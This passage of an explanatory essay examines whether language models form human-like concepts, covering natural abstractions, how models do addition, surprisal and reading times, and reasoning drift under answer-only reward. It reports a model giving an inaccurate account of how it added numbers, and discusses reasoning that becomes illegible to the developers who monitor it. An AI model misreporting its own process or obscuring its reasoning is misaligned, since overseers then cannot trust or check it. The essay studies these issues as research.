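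The models did badly on structures very different from those in their training data, and nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. A model that had found the universal description of matter should have been able to apply it to new molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models are still limited by their data and inductive biases, but they did not compare the models with human concepts. Physics can lead networks to similar representations that still differ from ours, so similarity among networks does not explain why language models resemble people.

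The words people use for smells reflect chemistry to a fair extent. In a study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Kumar and colleagues predicted from a molecule's chemical features whether people would call its smell "citrus", "woody" and so on. The predictions scored about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the predictions were far from perfect, the human nose and human habits could also have a large influence on the words people choose.

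Better tests are possible. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes using astronomy, where the physics of stars and galaxies provides an external standard. Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparisons with the brains of other species, and simulated worlds whose true structure researchers know because they built it. A simulated world with unfamiliar physics would be especially useful if people explored it too. Researchers could then check whether the networks had found the true variables, the concepts people came up with, or both.

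### Natural abstractions and AI safety

Some AI safety researchers hope that a version of the shared-world explanation is true. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, a fairly small number of high-level facts summarise the physical world well, many kinds of learner would find much the same summaries, and most everyday human concepts are among them. The standard example is a gas. Nobody can follow every molecule, but the energy, volume and number of molecules are enough to predict most of what the gas will do.

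Wentworth makes the idea precise with what he calls natural latents. Suppose someone tosses a weighted coin 1,000 times and divides the results into two batches of 500. You can estimate the coin's bias from either batch, typically to within about two percentage points, and once you know the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help you predict the other. The bias is a natural latent, a hidden variable that accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common and that an observer can recover from any one part. Wentworth has shown that learners with different internal models of the same data can translate such variables into each other's terms.

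The hypothesis matters for safety because people have to express what they want from an AI system in their own concepts. Someone who wants a system not to harm people needs something inside it that corresponds to "harm" and "people", and a system whose concepts were completely unlike ours might contain nothing that does. If every capable learner forms those concepts, researchers can hope to find them in future systems, monitor them, and perhaps build the systems' goals out of them. Methods that work on today's models would also be more likely to work on later ones.

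Even if the human-data explanation is right, a language model trained on human text probably has a usable concept of harm. But if that concept comes from the training data, we have less reason to expect it in the next system, because developers can change the data. A system that learned mainly from simulations, its own experiments or other models' output might have much less in common with us. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, shared some human chess concepts and lacked others.

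Wentworth's theorem does not fill this gap, since it concerns learners that model the same data. How a system divides into parts also depends on what the observer can measure. An observer can recover the coin's bias from a large batch of tosses but not from a single toss, so the bias is a natural latent only when the parts are large batches. Learners with different senses or instruments may divide the world into different parts and find different summaries.

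Supporters of the hypothesis have a good answer for concepts about people. People are part of the world, and a system that deals with them has to predict what they will do. Concepts such as promising, consent and harm help with that, even if the system was never trained on human writing, so a capable system would probably have something similar. But its concepts might have different boundaries from ours. For example, it could become very good at predicting what people will object to without distinguishing between harming them and merely offending them.

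The comparisons of vision with language models suggest that such differences could be common, because those models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. If a future system's concept of harm matched ours only that closely, the system would handle obvious cases well but could go wrong in unusual ones, where people would have the least experience to help them notice the mistake.

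Finding a concept in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to other models. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% expected from always guessing the more common outcome. Yet removing this information from the models' activity changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of their answers, depending on the problems tested. Researchers who hope to rely on human-like concepts will therefore have to check that each new system contains them and that they affect its behavior, especially if it has learned less from human text than earlier systems did.

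## Where networks trained on language work unlike people

A network trained only on human text can still do a task in a way the text never describes. Such cases show how far human data can make networks human-like. If human data were enough, more of it should always make a network more like people, and its internal steps should resemble ours. Researchers have checked this in detail for addition and reading.

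### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

At school, people learn to work out 36 + 59 from right to left. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, then add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, does the same sum when it has to answer immediately. It uses two parallel paths, with no separate step for carrying the 1. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

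When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them without that help. Text often calls for addition without showing the working. For example, the researchers found that the component for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model processed a table of astronomical measurements and had to predict the minute when one of them ended. That measurement had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

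The tracing method captures only part of what the model computes, so the model may also carry digits somewhere the researchers did not see. People don't always use the school method in their heads either. To add 36 and 59, some would add 60 to 36 and take away 1. But the model's description of its method is still poor evidence of what it did.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three other models that answered between 77% and 98% of sums correctly when both numbers were below 100. These models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles. On one circle, the numbers from 0 to 9 go round once, and 10 falls at the same point as 0. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. The table shows this for 36 + 59, leaving out whole turns.

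| Numbers in one turn | 36 | 59 | Sum | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95 or 195 |

The position on the line distinguishes 95 from 195. This may be the method found in Claude, described in more detail, because a rough reading of the largest circle would give the approximate size and the circle of ten would give the last digit.

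To test whether the models use these circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with what the line and circles predict for a different number. This shifted GPT-J towards the answer to the other sum, with 86% of the effect of copying in the real activity for that number. A smooth curve with as many adjustable terms had only 37% of the effect. The circles worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models must also represent numbers in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival account, in which models add by combining many rules of thumb.

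The circles the models use to represent numbers still show the influence of human data. People write numbers in base ten, probably because they have ten fingers, and this makes two, five and ten useful periods. A network trained on the texts of a society that counted in twelves would probably develop different circles. But the models seem to have found their own way of adding.

Writing from left to right can make addition harder for language models, because they must decide whether to carry before they write the later digits. Pupils avoid this problem by starting from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether the hundreds get an extra 1 depends on the ones, two columns away. Looking one digit ahead works fairly well for two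 numbers but fails when there are several.

### Better predictions, worse readers

People read unexpected words more slowly. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log q, where q is the probability a language model gives the word. This is also the model's error on that word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6. To test a model, researchers predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then measure how much adding the model's surprisals improves the prediction.

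In early studies, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting how long people took to read it. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among larger models. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion adjustable weights, on reading times from 181 people reading stories and 10 reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and each larger one did worse.

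Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, followed eight models through training. Most predicted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, when model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the larger models were consistently worse than the smaller ones at predicting reading times. Training on more human text had made these models worse at predicting where people slow down, even though it improved their predictions of what people write.

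One likely cause is that large models can draw on more knowledge than human readers. Oh and Schuler found that larger models underestimated reading times for nouns, adjectives and names more than smaller models did. Readers slow down at an unfamiliar surname, but a model trained on thousands of articles about the person gives it a high probability. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out another possible cause, that the models had seen the test passages during training.

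*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than a quarter of a second, but the brain response linked to activating the word's meaning comes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the reader sees it. So readers' eyes must often move on before they have fully worked out how the word fits the sentence. Language models learn such word-pair statistics early in training and more complicated patterns later.

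As Michaelov and Levy predicted, a model's surprisals matched reading times best at about the stage of training when they most resembled these simple statistics. For one family of models, the two kinds of match were correlated over training at 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of eye-tracking data. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that peak early in training and then decline will be highly correlated.

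A study of Chinese readers shows the limits of this explanation. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. The table shows how much surprisals from three of these models, taken late in training, improved predictions of total reading time. Scores can be compared only within a row.

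| What people read | 14 million weights | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel, but the largest did much worse than the smallest on the encyclopedia-style passages. Simple word statistics can't fully explain the difference. The largest model's surprisals moved away from these statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news, yet it lost 3% of its best score on the novel and 24% on the news. Zhu and colleagues don't know why, and they tested only one novel.

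The result also depends on which human response is measured. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same decline with brain scans. But Michaelov and Levy cite work in which better language models also better predicted the brain response to a word's meaning. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) defends large models by looking at their inner layers instead of only their final predictions. If a large model's inner layers still match readers, the model still forms human-like predictions and then improves on them.

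Models also underestimate the difficulty of sentences that mislead the reader. In "While Mia washed the dog barked", most people first think Mia washed the dog, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "barked". Surprisal correctly predicts a delay there, but a much shorter one than people show. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines whether models underestimate the delay because they keep more possible readings open than people can.

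### What text leaves out

These differences are less surprising given what text leaves out. Writers usually publish an answer without their discarded attempts, and a printed sentence doesn't show where its readers paused, so a network can reproduce the text using a different process from the one people use.

People and networks also work under different limits. They differ in memory and in the amount of text they learn from. Tosato and colleagues also point out that the brain constantly updates an internal state and keeps learning throughout life, whereas developers usually train a language model in one long run, and training it on something new can make it forget what it knew.

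Processing time may matter just as much. A reader can spend longer on a difficult word, while a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers. GPT-J, for example, has 28 layers to work out a sum before it produces the answer. Carrying from column to column has to be done one step at a time, so a fixed number of layers may favor working out the sum's size and last digit at the same time.

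Some differences between language models and people may come from knowledge the models lack. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2's activity to predict the brain responses of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They used another language model to suggest how the 100 worst-predicted sentences differed from the 100 best-predicted ones. The suggestions mostly concerned emotions, relationships between characters, and how characters interact with their surroundings. People learn much of this from experience and seldom write it down.

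Extra training on social and physical knowledge made the models match the brain recordings more closely, so human data can close some of these gaps. But the list of suggestions also included complex sentence structure, which has little to do with missing experience. In a second set of recordings, from one person listening to stories, only one of the ten best suggestions was statistically significant.

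### When training rewards the answer

Developers now train language models not only to imitate text but also to solve problems with answers that a program can check. The models write out their reasoning and are rewarded for correct answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) explains why this can make their reasoning less like ordinary human language. A model that learns from worked examples in ordinary language must match the working as well as the answer, so unusual wording counts as an error. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model may drift into odd grammar or give familiar words new meanings, and people sometimes can't follow its reasoning at all.

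*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models trained to reason in writing. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning. They then gave coherent answers, so they could evidently still write normally. Claude models wrote much more readable reasoning.

Nobody is sure whether the strange wording helps the models. A comment on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* gives an example from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, because it wouldn't need to repeat a word. The commenter thinks o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. The same page compares a model's reasoning to illegible personal notes, which may still be useful to their writer.

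The readable Claude models suggest that drift is avoidable, but outsiders don't know how Anthropic avoided it. Commenters on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* speculate that the company rewards readable reasoning or shows users an edited version. A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding all of them for correct answers but penalising some for departing from ordinary language. If both groups did equally well, the strange wording would have no use. If the penalised copies did worse, the strange wording would probably be helping the others to reason.

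Either result would fit what happened when networks invented their own signals. They were rewarded only for being understood, and they made the signals needlessly long. A model that reasons for a reward doesn't even need anyone else to understand its reasoning.

The influence of human data is therefore likely to weaken as reward takes up more of training, but unevenly. A model that learned human colour categories from text may keep them, because its reward for solving mathematics problems doesn't depend on how it categorises colours. Its reasoning is more likely to change, because each reward alters it directly. This matters for safety because developers read models' reasoning to check for bad intentions, and they can't assume it will stay readable just because the model first learned to write from people.

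### Concepts without a human word

Strange wording can still express familiar ideas. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models might use concepts that people don't have. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". The number circles would not qualify, because they represent a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way.

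Researchers have seldom looked for non-human concepts in networks. They usually start with a human idea such as refusal or deception, collect examples of it, and search the network for matching activity. Even when they let a program find patterns by itself, they tend to judge the patterns by whether people can label them. So if nearly every concept they find is human, the reason may be the network's training data or the researchers' methods.

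Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical argument that a network's states can be divided in far more ways than people could ever describe. Even ten units, each on or off, have 1,024 possible states, and the number of ways to divide those states into two groups has more than 300 digits. But nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, and the network doesn't use them. The argument therefore allows for many alien concepts but doesn't show that any exist.

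They therefore propose three requirements for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same pattern of activity repeatedly in a defined range of situations. Changing the pattern must change what the model computes or does. And descriptions of the pattern in human terms must keep failing or contradict one another. One invented example is a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the network might be using a more exact distinction.

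The first two requirements help separate a concept from noise. Almost any large disturbance will change a model's output, so researchers should compare the candidate with random changes of the same size. If strengthening the candidate changes the model's choice of tool in 30 of 100 tasks, while the random changes do so in 4 to 9, the candidate has an effect of its own. Researchers should also repeat the test on fresh data, because when they search thousands of patterns, some will pass by luck.

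The third requirement is harder to check, because failing to find a description doesn't prove that none exists. Tosato and colleagues point out that some units in language models respond to several unrelated things. A mixture of ordinary concepts could therefore easily look like one alien concept, so researchers would have to try to separate the mixture first.

Even when a pattern in a network is a single, stable concept, people may only lack a name for it. AlphaZero had chess concepts that people had missed, but grandmasters seem to have learned some of them from examples. Researchers could test a candidate concept from a language model in a similar way, by showing people cases where the pattern is active and cases where it isn't, then asking them to sort new ones. If people learned to do this, the concept would be new to them but one they could learn. If they kept failing while other networks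 learned it easily from the same examples, it would be a much stronger candidate for a concept that people can't form.
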